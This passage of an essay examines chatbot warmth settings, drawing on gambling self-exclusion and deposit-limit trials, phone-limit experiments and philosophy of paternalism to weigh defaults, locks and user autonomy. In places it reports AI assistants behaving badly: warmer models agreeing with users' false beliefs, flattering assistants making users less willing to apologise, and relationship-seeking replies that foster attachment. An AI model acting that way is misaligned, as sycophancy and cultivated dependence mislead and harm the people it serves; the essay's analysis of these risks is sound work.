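| Setting | Users | Extra risk of harm | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 950 million | 0.1% | 950,000 |
| More | 25 million | 1% | 250,000 |
| Less | 25 million | 0% | 0 |

The More setting is ten times as risky per user as Default, but Default causes 79% of the harm. If the company removed More, its 25 million users would go back to Default, where 25,000 of them would still come to harm, so the removal would prevent 225,000 cases. The company could prevent about as many by lowering the risk of Default from 0.1% to 0.076%. A small risk to a very large group can cause more cases than a high risk to a small one, which epidemiologists call the prevention paradox.

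Default does more harm in total than More whenever

(users on Default / users on More) > (extra risk of More / extra risk of Default)

In the example, the left side is 38 and the right side is 10. But the result depends heavily on how many people change the setting. If 20% did, the share in Skjuve and colleagues' screening question, and half of them chose More, then 100 million people would use More and 800 million would use Default. More would harm a million people and Default 800,000. Without figures on how many people use each setting, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which case is closer to the truth.

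The example also counts every harm as equally bad, and a real default might cause no extra harm. University researchers would struggle to find out. The four-week trial of friendly and distant assistants had 2,028 participants, and a risk of 0.1% would have harmed about two of them, far too few to distinguish from chance. A harm that affected almost a million people could go undetected in every trial published so far. The provider has the usage records to look for such a harm and is the only party that can change the default for everyone in a day.

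A poor default may also harm some people more than others. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (2021) found that nudges towards inferior options widened the gaps between people's choices, in experiments that included real retirement decisions. The effects depended on people's income and status, knowledge of the subject and comfort with numbers. If the same is true of assistants, an unsuitable default level of warmth would do most harm to the people who know least about how chatbots work, who may also be the least likely to find the setting that changes it.

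The provider therefore has a larger part in the outcome than talk of user choice suggests. People who stay on Default may never have made a decision about warmth, and OpenAI changed that setting's tone twice in three weeks in early 2026 without their doing anything. Even people who pick More choose only the direction, because OpenAI decides the baseline and how much warmth More adds to it. Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which customising an assistant gives people an illusion of control over a system that a company still largely controls.

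### Is there a neutral default?

A company can't easily avoid this influence by making its default neutral, because an assistant has to reply in some tone and each obvious candidate for a neutral one favours somebody. The plainest possible tone would suit people who want a tool, but it could also put people off, as the most distant assistant in the trial did with some participants at the final goodbye. Leaving the model as it came out of training isn't neutral either, because training makes some tones more likely than others. Choosing the tone most people say they like would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake of April 2025.

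Providers could also ask every new user to choose instead of setting a default. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* notes that designers determine the features of a default whether or not they mean to, and a compulsory question has the same problem. The company still has to decide the order of the options, their names and the sample replies, and users would answer differently if the options were called "warm" and "cold" rather than "chatty" and "focused".

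The timing of the question would matter too. The friendly assistants' lead in the trial was largest in the first session, so people asked on the first day would be choosing when warmth appeals to them most. A company could instead ask after a month, once people had tried more than one setting, but it would still have to choose how warm the assistant is during that month.

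## Do people protect themselves when given the tools?

A user who worries about growing attached to an assistant can set Warmth to Less, but they can switch back to More an hour later, perhaps at the kind of moment they were worried about. A company could add a lock that keeps anyone who chooses Less on that setting for a month. Economists call this precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices.

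A lock would help only if the people at risk used it and couldn't easily get around it. Gamblers and smartphone users have had similar tools for years, and their experience gives a rough idea of what to expect.

### How a self-exclusion register works

Gamblers can use self-exclusion, which means asking a company to bar them for a period and not let them back before it ends. Someone barred from one website can still open an account at another, so several countries have set up registers that cover every licensed company.

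Britain's register for online gambling, Gamstop, opened in April 2018. Gamstop sets out the process in its privacy policy:

1. The gambler gives their name, date of birth, addresses, email addresses and mobile numbers, and chooses six months, one year or five years.
2. Gamstop checks their identity, usually with questions only they should be able to answer or by comparing a photo of their face with an official document.
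3. Gambling companies send Gamstop their customers' details in scrambled form every day, and again whenever someone tries to log in or open an account.
4. If the details match an entry on the register, Gamstop tells the company, which should then refuse the customer.
5. When the period ends, the exclusion continues until the gambler contacts Gamstop and asks to leave. Gamstop then waits at least 24 hours before removing it.

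Nobody who registers with Gamstop can leave before their exclusion period ends. Gamstop treats registration as a contract rather than relying on consent, because people can normally withdraw consent to the use of their data. People who choose five years can also have the exclusion renew automatically, and can turn renewal off only in the last six months of each period.

Gamstop's weak point is matching people's details. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, warns in its advice page *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* that minor changes to a person's details can cause trouble, because Gamstop can only match what people have typed in.

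Sweden's register, Spelpaus, identifies people more reliably because they sign up with a national identity number and electronic identification. The Swedish Gambling Authority has run it since January 2019. Gamblers can exclude themselves for one, three, six or twelve months, and they also can't end the exclusion early. The authority says companies have to check the register at every login and before they send any marketing. Gamblers can't exclude themselves from just one company or one kind of game.

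Spelpaus exclusions end automatically, whereas Gamstop's continue until the person acts. Gamstop therefore makes staying out the default, and people tend to stick with defaults. Australia's BetStop is more lenient than either because it lets people cancel early. According to ACMA's *BetStop* statistics, 25,270 of the 65,430 people who had registered by the end of June 2026 had completed their exclusion or cancelled it.

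### Do the people at risk sign up?

Many people do. In July 2026, 614,738 people were on Britain's gambling self-exclusion register, and more than half had chosen to be excluded for five years, according to Gamstop (2026). The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, reported in January 2021 that about 340,000 adults in Britain had a gambling problem. That estimate is old, and some people register as a precaution, so the two numbers don't show what share of problem gamblers have signed up. Still, self-exclusion seems to be more than a token measure.

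A Swedish survey from May 2022 gives a better idea of who signs up for self-exclusion. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, questioned 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year and used a standard nine-item questionnaire to group them by how serious their gambling problems were.

| Level of gambling problems | People | Share who had ever used Spelpaus |
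|---|---|---|
| None | 830 | 2% |
| Low risk | 272 | 4% |
| Moderate risk | 189 | 17% |
| Problem gambling | 198 | 38% |

Problem gamblers were about 18 times as likely to have excluded themselves from gambling as people with no gambling problems, which suggests that people may know when they need protection. But more than three years after the self-exclusion register opened, 62% of the problem gamblers had never used it, even for a month.

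### Do exclusions hold?

Of the people who had excluded themselves, 49% had gambled during an exclusion, compared with 38% in a similar survey two years earlier. Those who broke their exclusion were more likely to have serious gambling problems. Of 392 people at moderate risk or worse, 107 had excluded themselves. Based on Håkansson and Komzia's percentages, the register had kept about 47 of them from gambling throughout their exclusion, or 12% of the 392 at-risk gamblers.

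The true success rate is probably higher. The survey recruited only people who had gambled in the past year, so anyone who had signed up, stopped and never gone back couldn't take part. It also counted lottery tickets, which people can buy in a grocery shop without breaking Spelpaus rules. Still, 40 people said they had played at online casinos while excluded, which is the kind of gambling the register is meant to stop.

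*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* found that patients at a treatment unit who gambled while excluded through Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion register, usually did so on foreign websites with no Swedish licence. These patients also more often had other psychiatric conditions. The register may therefore work least well for the people who are most unwell.

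In Britain, about 8% of Gamstop users have bet with unlicensed companies, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). Many of these companies' sites call themselves "non-Gamstop casinos" to advertise that the register doesn't cover them. The British and Swedish figures aren't comparable, because the Swedish survey asked about any gambling and left out people who had quit.

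The evidence on whether exclusion improves people's lives is weak. The research company Ipsos sent a survey to 175,000 Gamstop users in 2024, and 4,651 (2.7%) replied. According to the Gamstop Group, 75% of respondents no longer gambled online and 78% said the scheme had delivered the results they hoped for. More than one in four said gambling was still doing serious damage to their finances or mental health. People who had relapsed may have been less willing to answer, and the survey had no comparison group.

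The lack of a comparison group matters a great deal here because people tend to sign up when things are at their worst. During the 2026 World Cup, Gamstop's registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. Someone who registers after the worst week of their year would probably have a better month next anyway. A block on every licensed website probably helps, but the survey can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

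Some people do seem to miss the block once it has gone. In one quarter of 2025, Gamstop recorded 9,980 removals and 7,508 reinstatements.

### Trials of deposit limits

There is better evidence on a milder tool, the deposit limit, which caps how much a gambler can pay into an account in a day, week or month. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 new customers of Paf, a gambling company based in Finland's Åland Islands, for 90 days. These customers mainly played online slots. Paf randomly assigned them to see a prompt to set a limit while registering, just before their first deposit or just after it, or to see no prompt. Everyone could find the tool in a menu.

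Prompts made people much more likely to set a limit. Only 6.5% did so without a prompt, compared with 21.9% of those prompted after their first deposit, 38.8% of those prompted before it and 45.0% of those prompted at registration. But the prompts had no detectable effect on how much people lost, either overall or among the most active tenth.

Paf's limits were easy to escape. Customers could choose any amount, and about a third of the prompted customers who set a limit raised or removed it within the 90 days. When a deposit went over the limit, the refusal message included a link to change the limit. Customers could also gamble elsewhere, and the researchers couldn't see whether they did.

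The trial also shows why comparing people who use a tool with people who don't can mislead. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit and kept it lost more than those who set none, but among customers prompted at registration, those who did so lost less. The tool was the same, but different people had chosen it. A gambler who looks for a limit without being prompted probably already has a problem, while one who fills in a box on a form may just be careful. Ivanova and colleagues point out that their trial tested prompts and can't show what a sensible limit would do for someone who kept to it.

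Heirene and Gainsbury's Australian trial, *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (2021), found that customers who set limits went on to bet and lose less than customers who didn't. That comparison wasn't randomised, so the limits may not have caused the difference. The randomised part of the trial tested messages about limits. According to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, 0.71% of customers who got a message set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't, or about one extra person for every 160 messaged.

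The Behavioural Insights Team ran two trials with customers of bet365, a large British gambling company, who had no deposit limit. In the first, it invited 45,000 of them to set one, and 4% did. The usual menu offered limits of up to hundreds of thousands of pounds. When the researchers replaced it with an empty box, customers chose limits about 46% lower. They also deposited less over the next 30 days, an average of £361 rather than £446, but so few people had set limits that the difference could be due to chance.

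The second trial, described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021), tested ways to strengthen people's resolve. Some of the 23,592 customers were asked to choose a reason for setting a limit, and others to write advice for someone else who was setting one. They later got text messages reminding them of their reason or advice. Fewer people set limits in these groups than in the group with the ordinary tool, perhaps because the extra steps put them off. The messages made no detectable difference to deposits.

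Timing seems to matter more than persuasion. According to bet365, about half of new customers set a limit when they sign up, close to Paf's 45%, but only about 4% of existing customers did so when invited. This is a problem for a warmth lock, because the first day, when people may be most willing to set one, is also when a friendly assistant is most appealing.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

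Customers can usually lower a deposit limit at once but have to wait to raise it. At Paf the wait was seven days. In Britain it is at least 24 hours, after which the customer has to confirm the request, so someone who has forgotten about it keeps the old limit. Most British banks similarly make customers wait 48 or 72 hours to switch off a block on gambling payments.

The rule assumes that people judge better when they are calm. The Behavioural Insights Team distinguishes "cold" states, in which people usually set limits, from the "hot" states they can enter while gambling. A delay gives an urge time to pass, but it does little for a person who still wants to raise the limit a day later, and nothing if they can gamble on another website straight away. None of these trials compared different delays, so they can't show whether a day is long enough.

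Since 31 October 2025, Britain has required gambling companies to prompt customers to set a limit before their first deposit and to remind them every six months to review their account, according to the Gambling Commission's *New rules empowering consumers and boosting operator transparency* (2025). If British customers behave like Paf's, many more of them will set limits, but their losses may hardly change.

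The second stage, which took effect on 30 September 2026, defined "deposit limit". Suppose a customer with a weekly limit of £100 deposits £100 and then withdraws £60. They can't deposit any more that week under a gross limit, but they can deposit another £60 under a net limit. Companies had been offering different versions, and the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025) explains that this could confuse customers. Every company must now offer gross limits, and only gross limits can be called "deposit limits". The Gambling Commission also requires companies to leave the box for the amount empty, as the Behavioural Insights Team had recommended, and to prompt customers who have no limit once a year.

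Some countries make gambling limits compulsory. In 2016 Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, began requiring every player to set a monthly loss limit of no more than 20,000 kroner, or roughly €2,000. A compulsory limit solves the problem of low uptake, and a limit at a state monopoly covers most of the legal market, but it doesn't apply on foreign websites. Germany limits online sports betting deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed companies, while Belgium's weekly limit of €200 applies to each website separately and allows exemptions, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*.

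Gamblers don't necessarily resent being limited. Sweden imposed a temporary weekly deposit limit on online casinos during the pandemic. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) surveyed 619 gamblers who had reached the limit, and only 23% thought it was fairly bad or very bad. Of those who knew the limit had stopped them, 39% believed they had gambled less as a result, though this was self-reported.

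How people change their limits can also show who needs help. Ivanova and colleagues found that customers who raised or removed their limit lost more than those who kept it, and suggested that companies could treat such changes as a warning sign. An assistant's provider could likewise watch for people who repeatedly lock the warmth at a low level and then ask to unlock it.

### Limits on phone use

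The most encouraging evidence for precommitment comes from smartphones. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. They gave a random subset of participants an extra feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day.

Setting a limit was optional and earned people nothing, but 78% of those who had the feature used it. Over 12 weeks, people with the feature spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers than people without it.

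The result is hard to explain if people have perfect self-control. Someone who wants to spend half an hour on Instagram and can stop on time has no use for a limit. People who set limits that restrict their use must expect to want more time later than they now want themselves to spend, so they have a self-control problem and are at least partly aware of it.

People seem to be only partly aware of their self-control problems. Participants without the limits slightly underestimated how much they would use the apps in the following weeks, even after several rounds of predictions. The economists used a mathematical model fitted to the experiment to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The limits reduced use by about half that much. Some people may have set them too loosely because they misjudged their own future behaviour.

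In another part of the experiment, the economists paid people to use the apps less for about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, daily use was still 19 minutes lower than in the comparison group, and in the next three weeks it was 12 minutes lower. Use is partly a habit, so a temporary reduction can have a lasting effect. If talking to a warm assistant is also partly a habit, a lock of a month or so might still help after it ends.

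The phone limits were tested on volunteers who had agreed to let researchers track their phones in the first year of the pandemic, and who may have been unusually keen to cut down. Teenagers with TikTok's default reminder barely changed their behaviour. Another plausible reason the phone limits worked better than the prompts at Paf is that they covered every app on the phone, while a deposit limit at Paf covered only one of many gambling companies.

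### Is warmth enough like gambling?

Gamblers can see how much they have lost on a bank statement, and the rise in registrations after England's matches suggests that a fresh loss often prompts people to act. Attachment has no comparable measure, so a person may not notice how attached they are until the assistant changes or disappears, as some GPT-4o users found in August 2025. People who underestimate their screen time, which a phone can measure, are unlikely to be better at judging a feeling that grows by a point or two a week.

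A provider could supply some of the missing information by showing users how many hours they had talked to the assistant that month and how many of those were after midnight, much as British gambling companies must remind customers to review their transactions. Hours are only a rough guide to attachment, because a programmer may spend all day with an assistant and feel nothing for it. The provider could also occasionally ask users how sad they would be if the conversations ended.

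Stigma should be less of a problem for warmth settings than for gambling tools. People avoid gambling tools partly because they think the tools are only for problem gamblers, according to *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool*. Choosing a cooler tone doesn't imply that a user has a problem, since plenty of people choose one simply because they dislike exclamation marks.

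A warmth lock also requires people to give up much less than self-exclusion does. Self-exclusion is meant to end all access to gambling. Few people could give up an assistant they use for work, but a warmth lock would let them keep its help and lose only its warm manner. This ought to make more people willing to try it, including people whose worries are mild.

But the same feature limits what a lock can do. Someone with a neutral assistant can still confide in it late into every night, whereas an excluded gambler can't place even a small, sensible bet with a licensed company. If the harm comes mainly from the conversations, or from the human contact they replace, as the French and American experiments suggest it might, a cooler tone won't remove it. A time limit might work better for those users.

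The most serious difficulty is that people can switch to a substitute. A gambling register covers every licensed company, yet people still find unlicensed ones. Switching is easier with a warmth setting because it covers only one assistant. Someone who has locked ChatGPT on Less can open Gemini or a companion app in seconds, without having to move money or prove their age to a foreign casino. If ChatGPT's menu works through written instructions, they could probably undo the setting without leaving ChatGPT, by asking it to talk like a close friend.

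### What self-exclusion from warmth would require

A company would first have to decide what the lock excludes. "Less" is not a measured amount, and it could shift each time OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone. The company would need to score the assistant's replies for warmth and relationship-seeking, promise to keep the scores below a stated level, and test each new model against that level before moving locked users to it. British regulators had to intervene because "deposit limit" had come to mean different things at different companies, and "less warm" is much vaguer.

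The level shouldn't be as cold as possible, because the most distant assistant in the four-week trial left some people feeling worse about it when they said goodbye. A lock could also allow ordinary kindness and exclude only relationship-seeking, such as claims to have missed the user. This would probably suit people who fear attachment better than making the assistant colder overall, and it would let the assistant respond humanely if they mentioned a death or a crisis.

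The lock would then have to hold during conversation, so the assistant would have to politely decline requests to be more affectionate, and keep declining if the user called them role-play. In the simulations before the four-week trial, steering the model's activations was much more effective against such requests than written instructions were. Steering would be practical for a company running its own models, but the company would need to check that it didn't make the answers worse.

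A warmth setting could follow the gambling rule, with users able to lower the warmth at once but having to wait to raise it, and then confirm that they still wanted to. A 24-hour wait would outlast one bad evening but might not be enough for a bad month, so some users would want to lock the setting for a fixed period with no early exit, as on Gamstop. A provider could offer both options and see which one people choose and keep.

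It would also have to decide whether the lock applied to an account or a person. An account lock needs no new information, but the user can get around it by opening another account or using the assistant without logging in. A lock on a person requires an identity check. Gamblers already prove who they are to bet, so a self-exclusion register adds little to what companies know about them. An identity check would reveal more about chatbot users, many of whom use chatbots because nobody there knows who they are.

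A register covering many companies would require each company to check it at every login, and somebody would have to hold a list of people who had said, in effect, that they were at risk of becoming too attached to a machine. Gamstop scrambles the data that companies send it, which reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. Gambling registers also depend on licensing, which lets a government order every licensed company to take part. Most places have no equivalent licence for chatbots, and anyone with a good computer can download an open model and make it as affectionate as they like.

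A single company could start with a much simpler measure, an account lock with a delay, offered both at sign-up and after a month of use. It could offer the lock to a random half of its users, then compare loneliness, dependence and hours of use between the two halves, including people who declined the lock. Comparing only those who used the lock with those who didn't would repeat the mistake that Ivanova's trial exposed. Perhaps 4% of existing users would accept the lock, so the company would need a very large trial to detect any benefit.

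## Does letting users choose respect their autonomy?

A user who locks an assistant on Less for a month overrules a choice they may want to make later. A company that removes More overrules a choice some of its users want to make now. Many people would object to the removal in the name of autonomy, a person's authority over their own life. Their argument has three premises:

1. Adults should be free to make choices that mainly affect themselves, provided those choices are informed and voluntary.
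2. The warmth of a person's own assistant mainly affects that person.
3. People who choose a warmth setting make an informed and voluntary choice.

If all three are true, adults should be free to set the warmth of their own assistants.

That conclusion doesn't oblige any company to offer a warmth setting. A restaurant that leaves curry off its menu hasn't restricted anyone's freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. OpenAI wouldn't be acting paternalistically if it dropped the More setting to save money, but it would at least come close if it withdrew the setting from people who were using it, for their own good.

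### May adults make choices that are bad for them?

In *On Liberty*, the 1859 book behind much of this debate, Mill held that society may compel an adult only to protect other people, not to make him healthier, happier or better. Others may warn him, argue or plead with him, but the decision is his. Mill excluded children from the principle.

Mill based his case for individual liberty on its good effects and not on an abstract right. He argued that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings than any outsider does, and that a way of living that helps one person can crush another. People can't get shoes that fit unless the shoes are made to measure or they have a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thought a life was harder to fit than a shoe. The case for letting users choose an assistant's warmth is similar, since people with the same problem can want it to treat them quite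 differently.

But people can know their own feelings without knowing the risks. Cass Sunstein objects in The New York Review of Books that people are often too optimistic about their own risks, and that outsiders may know the probabilities better. A user choosing a warmth setting knows how lonely they are, but only OpenAI could find out what happened to the last million people who chose More. That is a good reason for OpenAI to tell users what it knows, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

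In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) gave another reason to leave adults alone, arguing that if the state treats them as children, they will in time become like children. In a later book, *Harm to Self*, he distinguished soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only with choices that aren't voluntary enough to count as the person's own. Hard paternalism would also protect competent adults from their fully voluntary choices.

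Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism. If a man is about to step onto the bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would hold him until it was clear that he understood the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to, while a hard paternalist might keep holding him.

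Feinberg thought that harm to a consenting adult is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls any such absolute rule fanaticism. He points out that a right against theft covers both a spare shirt button and a house, but matters much less for the button. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat-belt law takes almost nothing from them. Arneson thinks interference can be right if it is slight and prevents enormous harm. Another critic, Russ Shafer-Landau, wrote in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that he had once accepted Feinberg's case but had become less sure.

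On Arneson's view, the less a limit on warmth took from people, the easier it would be to justify. Most users would hardly notice a slightly lower maximum, but someone who talks to the assistant every night as a friend might feel the loss strongly.

In *Against autonomy* (2013), a summary of her book of the same name, Sarah Conly argues that the state should be allowed to stop people from defeating their own goals, even by banning cigarettes. She points out that people eat and smoke in ways that prevent them from living the long, healthy lives they want. She doesn't claim to know better than they do what their goals should be.

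A ban can still override how people rank their goals. A smoker may want both a long life and a cigarette after dinner, and may not be mistaken in accepting some risk of a shorter life for the cigarette. Someone who wants both close friends and a warm assistant to talk to at night faces a similar trade-off. *Against Paternalism*, a libertarian reply to Conly, adds that respecting people means taking their rights seriously as well as caring about their welfare. Sunstein takes a middle position in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, arguing that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but that very strong evidence might justify a ban.

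The evidence on warmth is far weaker than that. Pope, a legal scholar who defends hard paternalism in some cases, requires strong evidence of significant harm and the absence of any less restrictive remedy. A month with a friendlier assistant made no measurable difference to ordinary adults' emotional health, and no company has published a trial of warnings or delays on a warmth setting. So even someone who agrees with Conly has no case today for taking the More setting away from competent adults. A year-long trial in which More made many of its users depressed could persuade a hard paternalist to remove it, but Feinberg would still object unless the trial also showed that those users hadn't really chosen what they got.

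### Does the choice affect only the user?

Mill knew that people who harm themselves usually hurt somebody else too. He argued that society may step in when a person breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. If a man spends so extravagantly that he can't support his family, society may punish him for failing them, but not for the extravagance. He would have been just as much at fault if he had invested the money prudently. Mill also wrote that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk.

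By this test, a father who stays up until four in the morning talking to an assistant and then doesn't get his children to school has wronged them, just as much as if he had stayed up playing chess. A friend who gets fewer calls may be hurt, but usually has no right to them.

Mistakes at work are a clearer case of harm to others. If a nurse uses a very warm assistant to check a dose, and the warmth makes it more likely to agree with a wrong figure, the patient bears the risk. A hospital can reasonably lock the setting on its own systems, just as it chooses its other equipment.

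Quarrels are harder to classify. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering assistant became less willing to apologise, and the other person in the quarrel had not agreed to that. In a related experiment, however, a warm style alone made no detectable difference. So choosing More remains mainly the user's own business only if the assistant stays about as sycophantic as before.

The effects could also be too spread out to count under Mill's test. If assistants replace some human contact, as the experiment that took ChatGPT away from its users suggests, then each person who talks to friends less leaves those friends with slightly less company. No single friend has a claim, and Mill thought society could bear such indirect harms for the sake of freedom, but he was not considering one product with a billion users. Feinberg admitted that his argument assumes a workable line between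 conduct that mainly affects oneself and conduct that affects others. That line is blurred for a popular assistant, though nobody has measured how much choosing More in particular adds to the effect on others.

The company's conduct is a separate matter, because selling to the public affects other people by definition. Mill thought that alcohol sellers' real interest in encouraging excess justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise violate liberty. He also thought that banning a product restricts the buyer's liberty more than the seller's. So he would probably have accepted conditions on how a company offers More before a ban. Such conditions could apply to a company that profits when people talk for longer, even if each user's choice of More harmed nobody else.

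### What must a user know?

Mill argued that when harm is only a risk, others should warn a person and then not interfere. He thought that requiring sellers to label poisons did not violate liberty, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains.

A useful label for the More setting would cover at least three things. Warmer models have made more mistakes in some tests, especially when a user states a false belief. How much someone enjoys a friendly assistant on the first evening is a poor guide to how much they will a month later. Some people grow sadder at the thought of stopping even as they enjoy the conversations less. ChatGPT's menu describes the setting in a few words about sounding sincere and kind. OpenAI hasn't published error or attachment rates for its settings, so even a careful user can't look them up.

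That doesn't make every choice of More uninformed in the sense that matters. Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he required more when the possible harm was greater or harder to undo. Arneson lists the defects that count against a choice. Each could affect a warmth setting:

| Defect in the choice | How it could arise with a warmth setting |
|---|---|
| Coercion or duress | A controlling partner insists on the setting |
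| A mistake about a relevant fact | The user thinks More changes only the tone, when it also changes the answers |
| An emotional state unsuited to clear thinking | The user changes the setting in a panic at night |
| Faulty reasoning | The user infers that an assistant that sounds caring must be right |
| Lack of careful thought | The user taps More out of curiosity and forgets about it |

Thoughtlessness is probably the most common of these, and it hardly matters at first. Trying More for an afternoon risks little because the user can undo it in seconds. After a year, the setting is just as easy to change, but giving up a familiar, friendly voice may be much harder. The original choice may have been voluntary enough for an afternoon but not for a year, which is a reason to ask people again once they have some experience of the setting.

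### Can someone in distress choose?

Sadness doesn't by itself make a person incompetent. Adults in distress marry, divorce and change jobs, and few people think a company should make those decisions for them. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a commentary on Mill, points out that his exceptions to the rule against paternalism involve both an impaired decision and a harmful consequence. A tearful person who wants a gentler tone may be deciding in a poor state, but they don't need protection if that tone is harmless. Someone who calmly and knowingly accepts a risk also falls outside the exceptions, because their decision isn't impaired.

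Soft paternalism allows a short delay when nobody can tell whether a choice is impaired. Arneson (1980) quotes Feinberg's rule in *Mill versus Paternalism*: the state may prevent conduct that harms the person doing it only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. The delay has to be an honest attempt to find out, so a company that asked "Are you sure?" every day until the user gave in would be overriding the user's answer.

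Feinberg said that a nonvoluntary choice is no one's genuine choice, so it is as foreign to the person who makes it as a choice made by someone else. Arneson thinks this exaggerates. Some people are consistently impulsive. They dislike deliberating and would rather live with the results of acting quickly. If such a person taps More on the warmth setting at midnight without thinking, the choice is careless but entirely in character.

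### What if the setting creates the preference?

Suppose someone sets an assistant's warmth to More and says after a month that they would hate to lose it. Mill argued that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, or at least bearable. That evidence is weaker if the product created the desire. In the four-week trial, friendlier assistants left people wanting more AI companionship in future.

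People sometimes want something more after trying it because they have discovered its value, as when someone learns to enjoy opera. Someone who likes a warm assistant more after a month may have discovered that it helps them think, or may have lost touch with the people they used to call and have fewer good options left. In either case, they could give the same answers to a satisfaction survey. In a better test, users would spend a week on Default, choose again, and say whether they were happy with how their preference had changed. Even that test is imperfect, because users who missed the old voice during the week could take that feeling as proof of its value.

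Feinberg wouldn't have regarded a later change of preference as a reason to interfere. Arneson illustrates Feinberg's position with young adults who choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers often regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough now, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop them, because the present self has authority over the future one. On this view, a person who understands that More may increase their wish for company from a machine can accept that effect, but someone who didn't know this was mistaken about a relevant fact.

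### Which self should the setting obey?

Someone can choose More at 3 a.m. and wish at breakfast that they hadn't wanted it. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on the will, summarised in course notes from Pomona College, helps describe this conflict. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as talk to the assistant. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the stronger wish that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

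Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wanting a different desire to move him, and so in a sense acts against his own will. His willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and his "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. Assistant users who resemble each of the three might all spend the same number of hours with it. On Frankfurt's account, only the unwilling user has a will that differs from the one he wants, and a tool that helped him stop would make him freer. The willing user would find the same tool an obstacle.

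The second-order desire shouldn't always take priority, however. A widower who grew up believing that men shouldn't need comfort may wish he didn't want a kind voice. He might be freer if he gave up that wish and kept listening to the voice. The course notes raise this kind of case, along with the question of why the ranking should stop at second-order desires when people can have third-order ones. Greenspan, another philosopher, observes that a smoker can regret the effects of smoking without disowning the desire to smoke. Likewise, a user who says "I should really sleep more" isn't necessarily saying they want a colder assistant.

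Theories of precommitment concern what people may do about such conflicts in advance. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) noted that more people quit smoking at New Year than at any other time, and that relapses are also common in January. His article opens with lines from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to add more rope if he begs to be untied. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of binding oneself.

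Ulysses's crew has more reason to obey his order to keep him tied up than his later plea to be released, because he gave the order knowing what the song does, and releasing him would soon kill him. Few conflicts about warmth are so clear. A user choosing a setting at breakfast can consider the whole week and remember being tired on Tuesday. But the same user awake at 3 a.m. knows how bad the night is, which they may have forgotten or never imagined when they chose the setting. Someone who locked the assistant on Less in January might lose a parent in February and want more warmth.

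Schelling (1982) observed in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that the law usually refuses to enforce people's plans to bind their later selves. For example, a person can't sign a contract to be held at a weight-loss farm even if they later ask to leave. This is partly because outsiders often can't tell which self is the authentic one.

Mill opposed enforcing a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he thought freedom can't include the freedom to give up all future freedom. He also reported, with some sympathy, Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements about personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time. Feinberg was more permissive and thought people should be able to bind even their distant future selves.

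A month-long lock on warmth is acceptable on either view, because the user gives up very little, knows when it will end and keeps the assistant's help in the meantime. So if the user asked for a lock in advance, the setting should stay locked for that month. Otherwise, they should be able to change it whenever they like. A user who merely says at breakfast that they hope to talk less hasn't authorised anyone to hold them to it. Whether many people would use a lock, or find a way round it, is a separate question from whether it respects them.

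### What a restriction takes from people

Any restriction meant to protect vulnerable users implies that a company thinks some adults can't look after themselves. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) argues that people value choosing for more than getting what they like. Choice also has symbolic value. When adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them suggests that they aren't competent. Mill similarly objected to limiting the number of pubs, because he thought it treated workers as children and inconvenienced everyone because some would drink too much.

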